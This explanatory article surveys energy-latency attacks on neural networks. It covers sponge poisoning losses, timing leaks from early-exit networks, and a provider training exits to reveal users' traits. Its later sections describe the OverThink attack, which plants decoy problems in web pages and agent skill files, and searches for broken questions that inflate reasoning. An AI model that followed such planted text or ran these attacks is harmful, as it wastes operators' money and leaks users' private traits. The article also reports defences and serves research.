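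Sponge examples are inputs designed to increase energy use or response time. On image networks, they do this by leaving fewer zero activations to skip. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes two ways to make them. One is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes a set of inputs and keeps those that produce the fewest zeros. The other follows the gradient, so it requires full access to the network. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that images of a single colour can have a similar effect without a search.

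Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, moved the attack into training, so that ordinary inputs become expensive too. Their attacker minimises

total loss = L − λE, where E = Σ a² / (a² + σ)

L is the usual classification loss, and the sum runs over every activation a, which is any number the layers output. E approximates the number of nonzero activations. With σ at 0.0001, an activation of 0 adds nothing to E, one of 0.01 adds 0.5, and one of 0.1 adds 0.99. Turning zeros into small numbers therefore improves the training objective a lot, while making large numbers larger barely changes it.

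The choice of E matters. Earlier work on sponge examples used the overall size of the activations instead. When Cinà and colleagues used that measure in training, energy use mostly did not rise, and VGG-16's accuracy on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, fell from 77% to 27% or less.

They applied the energy term to only 5% or 15% of the training images, because an attacker may control only some of the updates to the weights. The choice between 5% and 15% made little difference. The table gives results for 15% with a strong attack (a high λ). The energy ratio is the energy the network uses on a zero-skipping chip, divided by what it would use without skipping. The last column gives the largest possible increase, which is 1 divided by the clean ratio.

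| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Energy ratio | Increase | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92.3% → 90.9% | 0.749 → 0.922 | 1.23× | 1.34× |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 88.0% → 87.9% | 0.689 → 0.894 | 1.30× | 1.45× |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.7% → 92.9% | 0.767 → 0.967 | 1.26× | 1.30× |
| Traffic signs | VGG-16 | 93.3% → 93.2% | 0.708 → 0.956 | 1.35× | 1.41× |
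| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 76.2% → 78.1% | 0.673 → 0.978 | 1.46× | 1.49× |
| CelebA | VGG-16 | 77.1% → 79.7% | 0.627 → 0.984 | 1.57× | 1.59× |

On CelebA, the attack undid about 96% of VGG-16's energy saving from zero-skipping. Energy use rose by only 57%, because zero-skipping had cut it by just 37%.

A buyer could set a limit on energy use, but the attacker can lower λ to stay just below it. The buyer also has no obvious normal value to compare with, since the clean networks' ratios ranged from 0.63 to 0.77. Further training with the sign of the energy term reversed can repair the network, but the buyer may have outsourced training because it was too expensive.

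### Why the effect depends on the hardware

These energy figures come from software that simulates a zero-skipping chip. Gu and colleagues point out that the usual programs for graphics processors generally don't skip scattered zeros. On such a processor, a poisoned network would do the same operations as a clean one and should use about the same energy.

Later results on image classifiers are also much smaller. te Lintelo and co-authors introduced SkipSponge, which edits a finished network without retraining it. The attacker raises some of the network's biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums, so that fewer sums are negative and ReLU produces fewer zeros. According to Gu and colleagues, SkipSponge needs less than 1% of the training data and raises energy use by 1.4% to 13.1%, depending on the model and the data. The same study found that sponge examples raised the energy use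 of image classifiers by at most about 3%, and could not reproduce the original results.

That 3% concerns altered inputs, so it doesn't contradict the 57% from sponge poisoning, where the attacker changes the network itself. The low figure does mean that the large increases from sponge examples don't apply to image classifiers. The best-known increase, about 30 times, was in language models, where most of the extra work was processing and generating more tokens.

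Another version of sponge poisoning targets multi-exit networks. Gu and colleagues describe it as both preventing early exits and increasing the energy each layer uses, and the two effects multiply. Suppose the cat network runs 48% of its computation on average, on a chip where skipping zeros reduces energy use to 70%. It then uses 0.48 × 0.7, or about 34%, of the energy of a full pass without skipping. A perfect attack would remove both savings and roughly triple the energy use. On a graphics processor that doesn't skip zeros, it would still roughly double the energy use (1 / 0.48 is about 2.1). Preventing early exits is therefore the more dependable part of the attack, since it doesn't require a special chip.

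### What the response time gives away

The exit an input takes also affects how quickly the model answers. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues timed VGG-16 with six exits on CIFAR-10 images. They used a graphics processor and a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read.

| Time in milliseconds | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 | Exit 5 | Exit 6 |
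|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.02 | 1.33 | 1.68 | 1.96 |
| Trusted execution environment | 2.27 | 4.54 | 6.79 | 9.59 | 16.15 | 18.37 |

Times for the same exit varied by only a few hundredths of a millisecond. The observer records the distribution of times for each exit, then matches each new answer to the exit whose distribution best fits its time. This method identified the correct exit more than 99% of the time for VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet in both settings. The protected environment hides the data, but its slower computation widens the gaps between exit times and makes the exits easier to tell apart.

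These measurements come from the server, where a cloud provider can take them. A distant user would see the same gaps mixed with network delays, which can exceed a fraction of a millisecond. Processing images in batches would also make the times harder to tell apart if every answer in a batch came back together.

A network that nobody has tampered with can also leak information this way, because some kinds of input are easier than others. If most of the pictures that leave the cat network at exit 1 are cats, a fast answer suggests a cat. Tian and colleagues report that Kannan and others used this idea in 2023 to infer the predicted class. The observer sees which exit an input took and guesses the class that most often leaves there. In 2024, Akinsanya and Brennan also inferred broader categories of classes and whether an input was an adversarial example.

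Exit information can also help an attacker work out whether a particular example was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If everyone in the training data had a certain disease, for example, this would reveal that a person had it. *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that multi-exit networks were less vulnerable than ordinary ones to existing membership inference attacks. But the number and depth of the exits strongly affected how well the attacks worked, and adding exit information made the attacks more effective. A likely reason is that a network is often more confident on images it trained on, so those images exit earlier.

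Their best attack for an outsider needed neither a copy of the model nor data similar to its training data. Response times can reveal the exit information, including the number of exits and their depths.

Language models can leak information in a similar way. In speculative decoding, the number of draft tokens that the full model accepts depends on the text. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that infers this number from network packet sizes and the boundaries between generation steps. It identified users' queries with over 90% accuracy without seeing the text.

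### Training a network to sort inputs by exit

Passive observers can learn only what the exits happen to reveal. Tian and colleagues studied a cloud provider that trains the network so that its exits reveal a property the provider chooses, which can be unrelated to the network's task. For example, a network that estimates people's ages could send pictures of white men to one particular exit.

The provider supplies both the network and the machines, but a trusted execution environment or a contract prevents it from seeing the inputs, the intermediate values or the answers. The provider also can't alter the program while it runs, and can only measure how long each answer takes.

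To plant the leak, the provider chooses a target exit and trains inputs with the property ("targeted" inputs) to be confident there and unconfident at every earlier exit. Other inputs get the opposite treatment. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, an invented version of the cat network that reveals grey photographs at exit 2 might behave like this:

| Picture | Confidence at exit 1 | Confidence at exit 2 | Leaves at |
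|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, easy | 0.45 | 0.96 | Exit 2 |
| Colour, easy | 0.95 | – | Exit 1 |
| Colour, hard | 0.50 | 0.45 | Exit 3 |

Two training techniques produce this pattern. One, selective label smoothing, changes the target probabilities used in training. A smoothed label lowers the correct class's target from the usual 1 to 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other classes. With ε at 0.6 and three classes, the target for a cat becomes 0.4 for "cat" and 0.3 each for "dog" and "fox". "Cat" still has the highest probability, so accuracy need not fall, but 0.4 is far below the exit threshold. At the target exit, inputs without the property get smoothed labels and targeted inputs get normal ones. Earlier exits use the reverse assignment.

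With two classes, this technique would give the correct class 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6 at an ε of 0.6, so Tian and colleagues lowered ε to 0.4 for their two-class task.

The other technique, entropy-covariance optimisation, pushes the two groups further apart. It adds this term to the loss at the target exit:

covariance of H and z = average of (H − mean H) × (z − mean z)

H is the entropy of the exit's output, and z is 1 for targeted inputs and 0 for the rest. Suppose a batch has two targeted images with an entropy of 0.2 and two others with an entropy of 1.0. The covariance of H and z is −0.2, whereas it would be 0 if all four images had the same entropy. Minimising the covariance lowers the entropy of targeted inputs and raises that of the others. The provider swaps the values of z at exits before the target, which reverses the effect, and trains exits after the target in the ordinary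 way.

Using both techniques from the start hurt accuracy, so the provider first trains a clean multi-exit network and then continues training it with the new loss. On CIFAR-10 this gave 91.1% accuracy, compared with 88.9% when training with the attack from the start.

### Ten properties on four datasets

Tian and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets, using networks that recognised objects (CIFAR-10), identified 50 people by their faces (VGGFace2), classified faces by race (UTKFace) and separated benign from malignant breast tissue in microscope images (BreakHis). In the main tests, the target was always the second-to-last exit.

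Precision is the share of inputs leaving at the target exit that have the property, and recall is the share of inputs with the property that leave there. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The baselines are random guessing and two methods that use the exits of a network that has not been tampered with.

| Dataset | Property | Precision | Recall | F1 | Best baseline F1 |
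|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Grey image | 77% | 85% | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Speckle noise | 78% | 80% | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 78% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| VGGFace2 | Young man | 93% | 81% | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| VGGFace2 | White man | 96% | 79% | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| VGGFace2 | Black-haired woman | 90% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| UTKFace | Child | 97% | 61% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| UTKFace | Senior | 89% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.31 |
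| BreakHis | Adenosis | 43% | 54% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| BreakHis | Fibroadenoma | 45% | 78% | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The average F1 was 0.73, against 0.25 for the best baseline. These figures are for a provider that knows the exit. When the provider had to infer the exit from times measured on a graphics processor, precision, recall and F1 each changed by at most about 1.6 points.

The attack works best on faces and worst on the medical images, where more than half of the inputs at the target exit did not have the property. Precision also depends on how common the property is. When the property was being a white man, 14.5% of the test images had it. If white men made up 1% of the pictures that users submitted, and the network behaved the same way on each group, precision would fall from 96% to about 61%. A provider looking for a rare property would therefore get many false alarms.

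When the loss omitted the special training at earlier exits, recall fell below 1%, because nearly all the targeted inputs left too soon or missed the target exit. When it omitted the special training at the target exit, precision for white men fell from 96% to 46%. For this property, removing label smoothing cut F1 from 0.87 to 0.07, while removing the covariance term cut it only to 0.83.

The attack also worked on ResNet-56 and MobileNet, with F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.83. It could reveal three groups of people at once by sending each to a different exit. Buyers who add their own exits to a supplied network are also vulnerable. When the provider manipulated only the main network, F1 was still at least 0.59 on the two properties tested.

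### Would the buyer notice?

Accuracy never fell by as much as 1.3 points in the ten cases, and it rose in the tests on faces. But the comparison may favour the attack, because the manipulated networks had 100 more rounds of training than the clean ones. This training adjusted the main network and its exits together, which Kubaty and colleagues found improves multi-exit networks. A clean network with the same extra training might have been more accurate, so the true loss could be larger.

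Speed changed little in eight of the ten cases. On the medical images, the speedup over a network without exits fell from 3.17 to 2.62 for adenosis and from 2.89 to 2.18 for fibroadenoma, so the average image took 21% and 33% more computation, respectively. MobileNet's speedup on CIFAR-10 fell more, from 2.79 to 2.04. A buyer could notice such a change by comparing the network with a clean version, but without one would see only a useful speedup.

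Tian and colleagues suggested inspecting the weights before deployment or training the network further on trusted data, but tested neither. A buyer could also run labelled pictures through the network and check whether one group keeps leaving at the same exit, but would have to guess which property the provider had chosen.

### Hiding the exit time

The defences that Tian and colleagues did test make the response time less informative. Under randomised exit, an input that passes the exit test leaves only with probability p and otherwise continues. Suppose p is 0.5 and the easy cat picture passes the test at exits 1 and 2. It leaves at exit 1 half the time, at exit 2 a quarter of the time and at exit 3 the rest. Its average cost rises from 0.3 to

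0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55

The alternative is to add a random amount of useless computation after the input exits. The test simulated this by adding random delays to the recorded times. Both defences lowered the attack's F1 but also reduced the speedup. The tests covered only one property, grey images on CIFAR-10, so they don't show how much protection the other properties would get for the same loss of speed.

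A fixed response time would hide the exit completely, because every answer would take as long as the slowest one. Tian and colleagues did not test this, but their measurements give an estimate of the added delay. On the graphics processor, an image that leaves VGG-16 at the first exit would take 1.96 milliseconds instead of 0.41, nearly five times as long. In the trusted execution environment, it would take 18.37 milliseconds instead of 2.27, about eight times as long.

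How much computation the padding adds depends on how the system fills the extra time. If it runs useless operations, it loses everything that early exits saved. A network with a speedup of s saves 1 − 1/s of the computation, so the clean VGG-16 networks would lose savings of about 54% on CIFAR-10 (for the grey-image test), 34% on VGGFace2 (white men) and 68% on BreakHis (adenosis). If the system waits instead, users lose the faster answers but the operator keeps most of the savings in computation and energy. Waiting may not be enough against a cloud provider, which might be able to see when the processor goes idle. The padding would also have to run inside the protected environment, out of the provider's control.

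Padding response times to a few fixed values instead of one would keep part of the speed. In the cat network, 85% of pictures leave at the first two exits. If answers from exit 1 were held until the time exit 2 takes, the average time would rise from 0.48 to 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.66 of the full network's. Pictures that the provider had steered to exit 2 would then be hidden among the many that leave at exit 1. But a provider who expected this could steer them to the last exit instead, and their response times would still distinguish them from pictures that left early.

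## Reasoning models: overthinking measured in tokens

An attack on a multi-exit network can at most force an input through every layer. Reasoning models have no such limit. These language models write out intermediate steps as reasoning tokens before they answer, and each token takes another pass through the network. They can also keep writing after they have the answer. Researchers call this overthinking too, but they measure it in tokens. A reasoning model overthinks when it writes more reasoning tokens than it needs to reach the answer.

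### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models to add 2 and 3. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, reached the answer after 39 tokens. It then wrote 12 more solutions, including one by subtraction and others in binary and Roman numerals, and finished after 901 tokens. On average, reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens on this question as conventional language models.

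To measure the waste on whole sets of problems, Chen and colleagues split each response into solutions, where a solution is a stretch of text that states an answer. They then calculate

outcome efficiency = average of (tokens up to the first correct answer / all tokens)

A response that never states the correct answer counts as 0. For the sum above, the efficiency is 39 / 901, or 4.3%. The table compares DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with Llama 3.3 70B, a conventional model that gives a single solution.

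| Problems | Llama accuracy | Llama tokens | R1 accuracy | R1 tokens | R1 efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school (ASDIV) | 95.6% | 166 | 97.1% | 845 | 45.9% |
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 92.6% | 220 | 96.4% | 1,056 | 48.9% |
| Competition (MATH500) | 75.4% | 553 | 96.4% | 2,704 | 51.0% |

R1 generated about five times as many tokens as Llama on both the easiest and the hardest set. Its accuracy was 1.5 points higher than Llama's on the easiest set and 21 points higher on the hardest. The two models also differ in size and training, so the extra tokens may not explain all of the improvement.

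Calculating the efficiency figure requires the answer key, as does finding the ideal exit that Kaya and colleagues used for image classifiers. A model has no answer key to confirm that its first solution is right, and some of the later solutions are checks. When a response contained the correct answer, the first solution had it in more than 92% of cases. Always stopping there would lose up to 8% of the problems that the models eventually solved.

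Still, much of the text was unnecessary. After Chen and colleagues trained QwQ on its own more efficient responses, it used 48.6% fewer tokens on MATH500 with the same accuracy.

### Length is not the same as waste

A long answer to a hard question is not necessarily overthinking. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that wrong responses to competition problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens, while correct ones averaged fewer than 3,000. Much of this gap probably reflects the difficulty of the questions rather than errors caused by long reasoning, because the questions that a model always got right had the shortest responses and those it always got wrong had the longest.

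The same caution applies to the inverted U that *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes, in which accuracy rises with reasoning length and then falls. A study can show that the extra tokens lowered accuracy only if it compares short and long reasoning on the same question.

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) compares Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On simple problems such as date arithmetic, reasoning helped most in models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters. A small model may therefore need a number of tokens that would be wasteful for a large one.

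*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found that questions about simple numerical facts triggered long reasoning that did not improve accuracy in four out of five models. It suggests that training on mathematics leads models to treat any number as a sign of a hard calculation. It also gives examples of destructive overthinking, where a model states the correct answer, then introduces conflicting information and ends with a wrong answer.

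Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, found many such cases in models whose weights had been rounded to save memory. Heavy rounding made the models less accurate and their reasoning longer. In up to 52% of the failures, the correct answer appeared in the reasoning but not as the final answer. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses, as with the image classifiers. The 52% figure is the highest across the tests and applies only to rounded models.

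### Stopping on confidence or agreement

Early exit for a reasoning model means stopping its reasoning partway and making it answer. The model normally writes a special marker when it finishes reasoning, then writes the answer. An exit method inserts this marker earlier. Only someone who runs the model can do this, but it needs no further training.

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tested two methods for deciding when to stop reasoning. When the model writes "Wait", which often means that it is about to reconsider, DEER has it produce a trial answer and stops if the model's confidence in that answer exceeds a threshold. DynaSoR asks for a trial answer at fixed intervals and stops when the answers agree. These methods closely resemble the confidence and patience rules in multi-exit networks, but they check at points in the text instead of at layers.

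The tests covered four models on five sets of mathematics and science questions. The savings in the table are calculated from Koh and colleagues' average token counts and are relative to the same model reasoning until it stops on its own.

| Model | Method | Reasoning tokens saved | All tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | DEER | 26% | 19% | 51.7% → 42.5% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | DynaSoR | 48% | 36% | 51.7% → 43.2% |
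| R1-Distill 14B | DEER | 22% | 4% | 76.9% → 73.3% |
| R1-Distill 14B | DynaSoR | 45% | 14% | 76.9% → 74.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | DEER | 32% | 26% | 83.5% → 82.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | DynaSoR | 64% | 40% | 83.5% → 73.3% |
| QwQ 32B | DEER | 44% | 9% | 83.1% → 83.2% |
| QwQ 32B | DynaSoR | 57% | 25% | 83.1% → 84.2% |

The two columns of savings differ because the answers grew longer. With DEER, QwQ generated 2,161 fewer reasoning tokens per question but 1,646 more answer tokens, which cancelled about three quarters of the saving. Generating the trial answers also takes computation, which a count of the final text leaves out.

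### Reasoning that resumes after the marker

In many of the longer answers, the model kept reasoning after the inserted marker and later wrote a second one. With DEER, this happened in 34% of responses from QwQ and 16% from R1-Distill 14B, but in about 2% or fewer from the other two models. Answer sections were typically more than twice as long in responses with a second marker as in those without one, and more than ten times as long for QwQ with DynaSoR.

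Koh and colleagues examined R1-Distill 14B with DEER. On competition problems, a second marker never appeared when the model had ended its reasoning by itself, but it appeared in about 40% of responses when DEER had removed more than 90% of the reasoning. Across all five sets, the text before the second marker tended to be longer when DEER had cut more reasoning (a correlation of 0.67). This text contained nearly all of the answer section's "Wait"s, so it resembles the reasoning that DEER had cut off.

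One cause seems to be that the model gives the inserted marker too little attention. Koh and colleagues tested this by adding a constant to the attention score that the marker receives while the model writes its answer. In R1-Distill 14B with DEER, second markers fell from 16.3% to 3.8% of responses, and the average answer section shrank from 1,252 to 667 tokens. Forbidding a second marker made answer sections longer (2,189 tokens) and lowered accuracy by about four points, so the second marker itself was not the problem. Extra attention helped less in QwQ. QwQ produced second markers in 60% of responses even when it skipped the reasoning phase, which suggests that it learned this behavior in training.

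Some of the resumed reasoning was useful. On the 99 competition problems where R1-Distill 14B had resumed, the extra attention to the marker lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. In those cases the exit rule had probably stopped the reasoning too soon, and the model corrected the mistake by continuing.

### OverThink: problems planted in documents

Many applications let a reasoning model read web pages or files before it answers. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) showed that whoever writes those pages can make the model reason much longer. The attacker adds an unrelated problem to a page, along with a reason for the model to solve it. When a user asks an ordinary question, the model works on the added problem too, but the user still gets a normal answer. Providers often hide the reasoning but charge for it, so the application pays for work its users never see.

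The attacker needs a problem that takes many tokens, even if people don't find it hard. Across three models, a Sudoku took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the problems that use the most tokens have many small steps that the model can check, because each check may send it back to an earlier step. They mostly used Markov decision processes, textbook exercises in planning under uncertainty. In stronger versions of the attack, a language model writes variants of the planted problem, and the attacker keeps those that produce the longest reasoning.

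The main test used a general version of the attack, which adds the same text to any page regardless of subject. It covered nine models and three sets of questions: SQuAD (short passages), FreshQA (long web articles) and MuSR (invented stories that require several steps of deduction). The last three columns show the number of reasoning tokens each model used under attack, as a multiple of the number it used without the attack.

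| Model | Reasoning tokens under attack, SQuAD | SQuAD | FreshQA | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 7,440 | 46× | 13× | 6–10× |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6,120 | 39× | 13× | 3–6× |
| o4-mini | 3,310 | 36× | 9× | 5–12× |
| o3-mini | 4,900 | 35× | 4× | 5–8× |
| Grok | 11,730 | 27× | 11× | 7–11× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4,450 | 20× | 6× | 1–2× |
| GPT-5 | 2,940 | 20× | 6× | 5–7× |
| Claude 3.7 | 2,870 | 20× | 5× | 3× |
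| Mistral | 3,490 | 13× | 3× | 3–5× |

The often-quoted figure of 46 times comes from one model, o1, on the easiest dataset, SQuAD, where it normally used only 160 reasoning tokens. The planted problem added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens on every dataset, so the ratio is this high mainly because o1's normal token count on SQuAD was so low.

The bill grows by a smaller factor because it also covers the text the model reads. Kumar and colleagues give prices for a related model, o1-pro, whose output tokens cost four times as much as its input tokens. At that ratio, the attack on o1 would multiply the cost of a SQuAD question by about 33, but that of a FreshQA question by only 3.7, because the model already reads more than 7,000 tokens per FreshQA question without the attack.

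The answers mostly stayed correct under attack. On FreshQA, accuracy rose or fell by at most five points. But Grok's accuracy fell from 100% to 90% on SQuAD, and Claude 3.7's fell from 80% to 66% on MuSR's murder mysteries.

A tailored version of the attack makes the planted problem look like part of the page's subject, which makes it harder to remove. The paper's introduction gives 7.8 times as the largest increase for tailored attacks, without naming the model or the questions, but its detailed results on FreshQA are much higher. There, the tailored attack made GPT-5 use 24.2 times as many reasoning tokens as normal, or 27.7 times when the attacker also optimised the planted problem. The figure for the general attack was 6.4 times.

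Newer models were no more resistant. GPT-5 and o3-mini each normally generated about 560 reasoning tokens on FreshQA, but under the general attack GPT-5 generated 3,610 and o3-mini 2,180. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, generated about 3,900, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7.

Kumar and colleagues also attacked coding agents, which read and write files on their own. They planted the problem in a "skill" file, a set of instructions that an agent loads for a type of task. Reasoning tokens rose 12.7-fold in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, 4.3-fold in Codex and 2.8-fold in Claude Code. All the resulting programs passed their tests. Reasoning tokens understate the effect on Claude Code. Its output tokens rose 4.2-fold, from 2,495 to 10,545, partly because agents wrote extra files to solve the planted problem.

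### Removing the planted problem

Three commercial or open tools that screen prompts for attacks (Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard) flagged nothing, since a planning exercise contains nothing harmful. Kumar and colleagues then tried having a language model filter out irrelevant text or paraphrase the page before the reasoning model read it. These are the results on MuSR:

| Defence | Attack | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
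|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% |
| None | General | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | General | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | General | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Tailored | 820 | 40% |

Kumar and colleagues call the defences largely ineffective, but three of the four combinations removed most or all of the slowdown. The defences did lower accuracy, because the rewriting also removed or changed facts that the question depended on. The tailored attack exploits this by tying the planted problem to those facts. The accuracy figures are rough. Accuracy oddly rose from 60% to 100% under an undefended attack, and the paper's text gives 40% instead of 30% for filtering against the tailored version.

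An operator who can see the reasoning could also watch it for work on unrelated problems, or use only the user's question, which the attacker doesn't control, to decide how much reasoning to allow. Kumar and colleagues propose both defenses but didn't test them.

### Questions that don't match their premises

OverThink gives the model a second problem that it can solve, whereas *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, ICML 2026) makes the original question faulty. Fan and others had earlier found that reasoning models often go in circles when a question lacks a necessary fact, instead of pointing out that it has no answer. Fan and others wrote such questions by hand, and Wang and colleagues automated the search for them.

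They split ordinary problems into premises and a final question, then use a genetic algorithm to recombine them. It swaps questions or premises between problems, deletes premises and inserts unrelated ones. A problem might end up with premises about the price of pens and a question about the speed of a train. The algorithm keeps the versions with the highest score:

score = α × length of the reasoning + (1 − α) × number of hesitation words

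Both quantities are first put on a common scale, and α sets their relative weight. Hesitation words are those that signal doubt or correction. Wang and colleagues report that this combination works better than length alone.

The attacker needs only the model's responses. In tests on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack lengthened the output by up to 26.1 times on MATH, a set of competition problems. Wang and colleagues also report that questions developed on a small model worked on large commercial ones.

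The attacker in this case asks the question directly, so there is no other user whose answer must stay correct. The service can refuse the question without denying another user an answer, which it can't do under OverThink. A question with no answer also fits the definition of overthinking poorly, because no number of tokens is enough to answer it. The model starts wasting tokens once it has enough information to report that the question makes no sense.

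Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, distinguish overthinking, where the text stays on the task and the model still stops normally, from "unbounded drift", where the text loops or strays from the task. They point out that length alone cannot separate the two. By their definitions, a broken question could cause either. They classify OverThink as overthinking, but it fits imperfectly because the planted problem has nothing to do with the user's task.

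### A fixed depth and a token limit

As with early-exit networks, someone who controls part of the input can make a reasoning model stop later without making its answer wrong. Attacks on reasoning models seem to transfer more easily, though. Planted problems that Kumar and colleagues optimised on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tokens by a factor of 12.0, compared with 10.5 for problems optimised on R1 itself. The image changes and reworded texts used against early-exit networks usually lost much of their effect on another network, probably because they exploit a particular network's weights, whereas a planted Sudoku takes many steps for any model that tries to solve it. Transfer between reasoning models still varied, since problems optimised on o1-mini increased o1's tokens by a factor of only 2.9.

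The largest possible slowdown also has a different form:

multi-exit network: full cost / normal cost

reasoning model: token limit / normal number of tokens

The VGG-16 that DeepSloth attacked normally used 23% of its full computation, so no input could make it do more than about 4.3 times its normal work. A reasoning model that normally writes 160 tokens and has a limit of 32,000 could write 200 times as many. Gu and colleagues note that the limit may be a set number of tokens, the longest text the model can handle or a cap on running time. They also note that each new token takes somewhat more computation as the text grows, because the model attends to everything before it, so total computation can rise faster than the token count.

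A multi-exit network still returns an answer when it reaches its last layer, but a reasoning model may reach its token limit before it starts its answer. Kumar and colleagues warn that the application's operator can then pay for an empty response. A lower limit reduces what an attack can cost, but it also cuts off reasoning on hard questions that need more tokens.

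## When lost savings become a system failure, and what limits the damage

An attack that disables every exit makes a multi-exit network do about as much work as the same network without exits. When they introduce DeepSloth, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a multi-exit network saves no computation on a worst-case input. An operator who ran the ordinary network would do the full computation for every input anyway, so it is unclear what harm the attack does.

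If the system can still run the full network on every input, an attack that defeats the early exits only removes the savings. But operators often add exits because the system can't do this. They buy fewer servers, fit a smaller battery or promise faster answers, and running the full network may then take more computing power, energy or time than the system has available.

### How much hostile traffic fills the servers

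The figures in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose an average input costs 0.57 of a full pass, about what VGG-16 needed on Tiny ImageNet with the ideal exit that Kaya and colleagues used, and the servers are busy 80% of the time. If a share h of the inputs is hostile and each of those costs a full pass, the load becomes

load = 0.8 × (0.57 × (1 − h) + h) / 0.57

The load reaches 1, which means the servers are full, when h is 0.33. About a third of the traffic would have to be hostile. For any average cost c and starting load L, the share is

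h = c × (1/L − 1) / (1 − c)

This assumes that hostile inputs replace ordinary ones, as when an attacker takes over some of the cameras. An attacker who sends new requests adds to the normal traffic, so they need fewer hostile inputs. The table shows both cases, along with the number of ordinary requests that would fill the same servers.

| Starting load | Hostile share, same total traffic | Extra hostile requests per 100 normal ones | Extra ordinary requests per 100 normal ones |
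|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | never full | 57 | 100 |
| 60% | 88% | 38 | 67 |
| 70% | 57% | 24 | 43 |
| 80% | 33% | 14 | 25 |
| 90% | 15% | 6 | 11 |
| 95% | 7% | 3 | 5 |

Altered inputs reduce the number of extra requests an attacker needs by 43%, equal to the share of computation that the exits had saved. An attacker who can send unlimited requests gains little from this and could flood the service with ordinary requests instead. The attack is more useful to someone who pays for requests, faces a limit on them, or can alter other people's inputs without sending requests of their own.

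The more computation a network saves by exiting early, the less hostile traffic its servers can handle. In the DeepSloth tests, VGG-16 normally used 23% of the computation of a full pass on CIFAR-10. If its servers were running at 80% load, they would reach capacity once 7.5% of the traffic was hostile.

Users would notice slower responses before the servers were full. In a simple queueing model, where arrivals and processing times vary randomly, the average response time is the average processing time divided by (1 − load). In the first example, a hostile share of 10% raises the response time by 54%, 20% nearly triples it, and 30% makes it about 13 times as long. The model is rough because a multi-exit network has only a few possible processing times.

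GateDrain, the attack that makes a device send more images to the cloud, shows the same effect in a more detailed case study. Gu and colleagues report that it multiplied demand on the cloud by 2.16. When the cloud was already near capacity, the 99th-percentile response time for honest users became 2.26 to 12.8 times as long, depending on how requests arrived, even though these users' own images were unaltered.

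### Deadlines and batteries

A slower network delays the whole system only in proportion to its share of the total response time. If the network normally accounts for a share f of that time and an attack makes it A times slower, Gu and colleagues give the slowdown of the whole system as

total slowdown = 1 + f × (A − 1)

This assumes the steps run one after another. The table applies the formula to two networks that normally use 0.57 and 0.23 of the computation of a full pass. Disabling all their exits gives A values of about 1.75 and 4.35, respectively.

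| Network's share of response time | Total slowdown, average cost 0.57 | Total slowdown, average cost 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.68 | 4.01 |
| 50% | 1.38 | 2.67 |
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.67 |
| 5% | 1.04 | 1.17 |

If a network accounts for half of the normal response time and the deadline is 1.5 times that response time, the average answer is late only when the network takes more than twice as long as usual. Disabling the exits would slow the second network that much, but not the first.

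The formula also explains why a large published slowdown can shrink in a complete system. SlowTrack, an attack on the cameras of self-driving cars, made the step that tracks objects from frame to frame 454 times slower on average, but the whole camera system only 28 times slower. By the formula, tracking normally took about 6% of the system's running time. Even so, about 95% of the simulated cars crashed, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. The outcome depends on what the car does when data arrive late. Gu and colleagues point out that a car designed to stop safely would go out of service instead of crashing.

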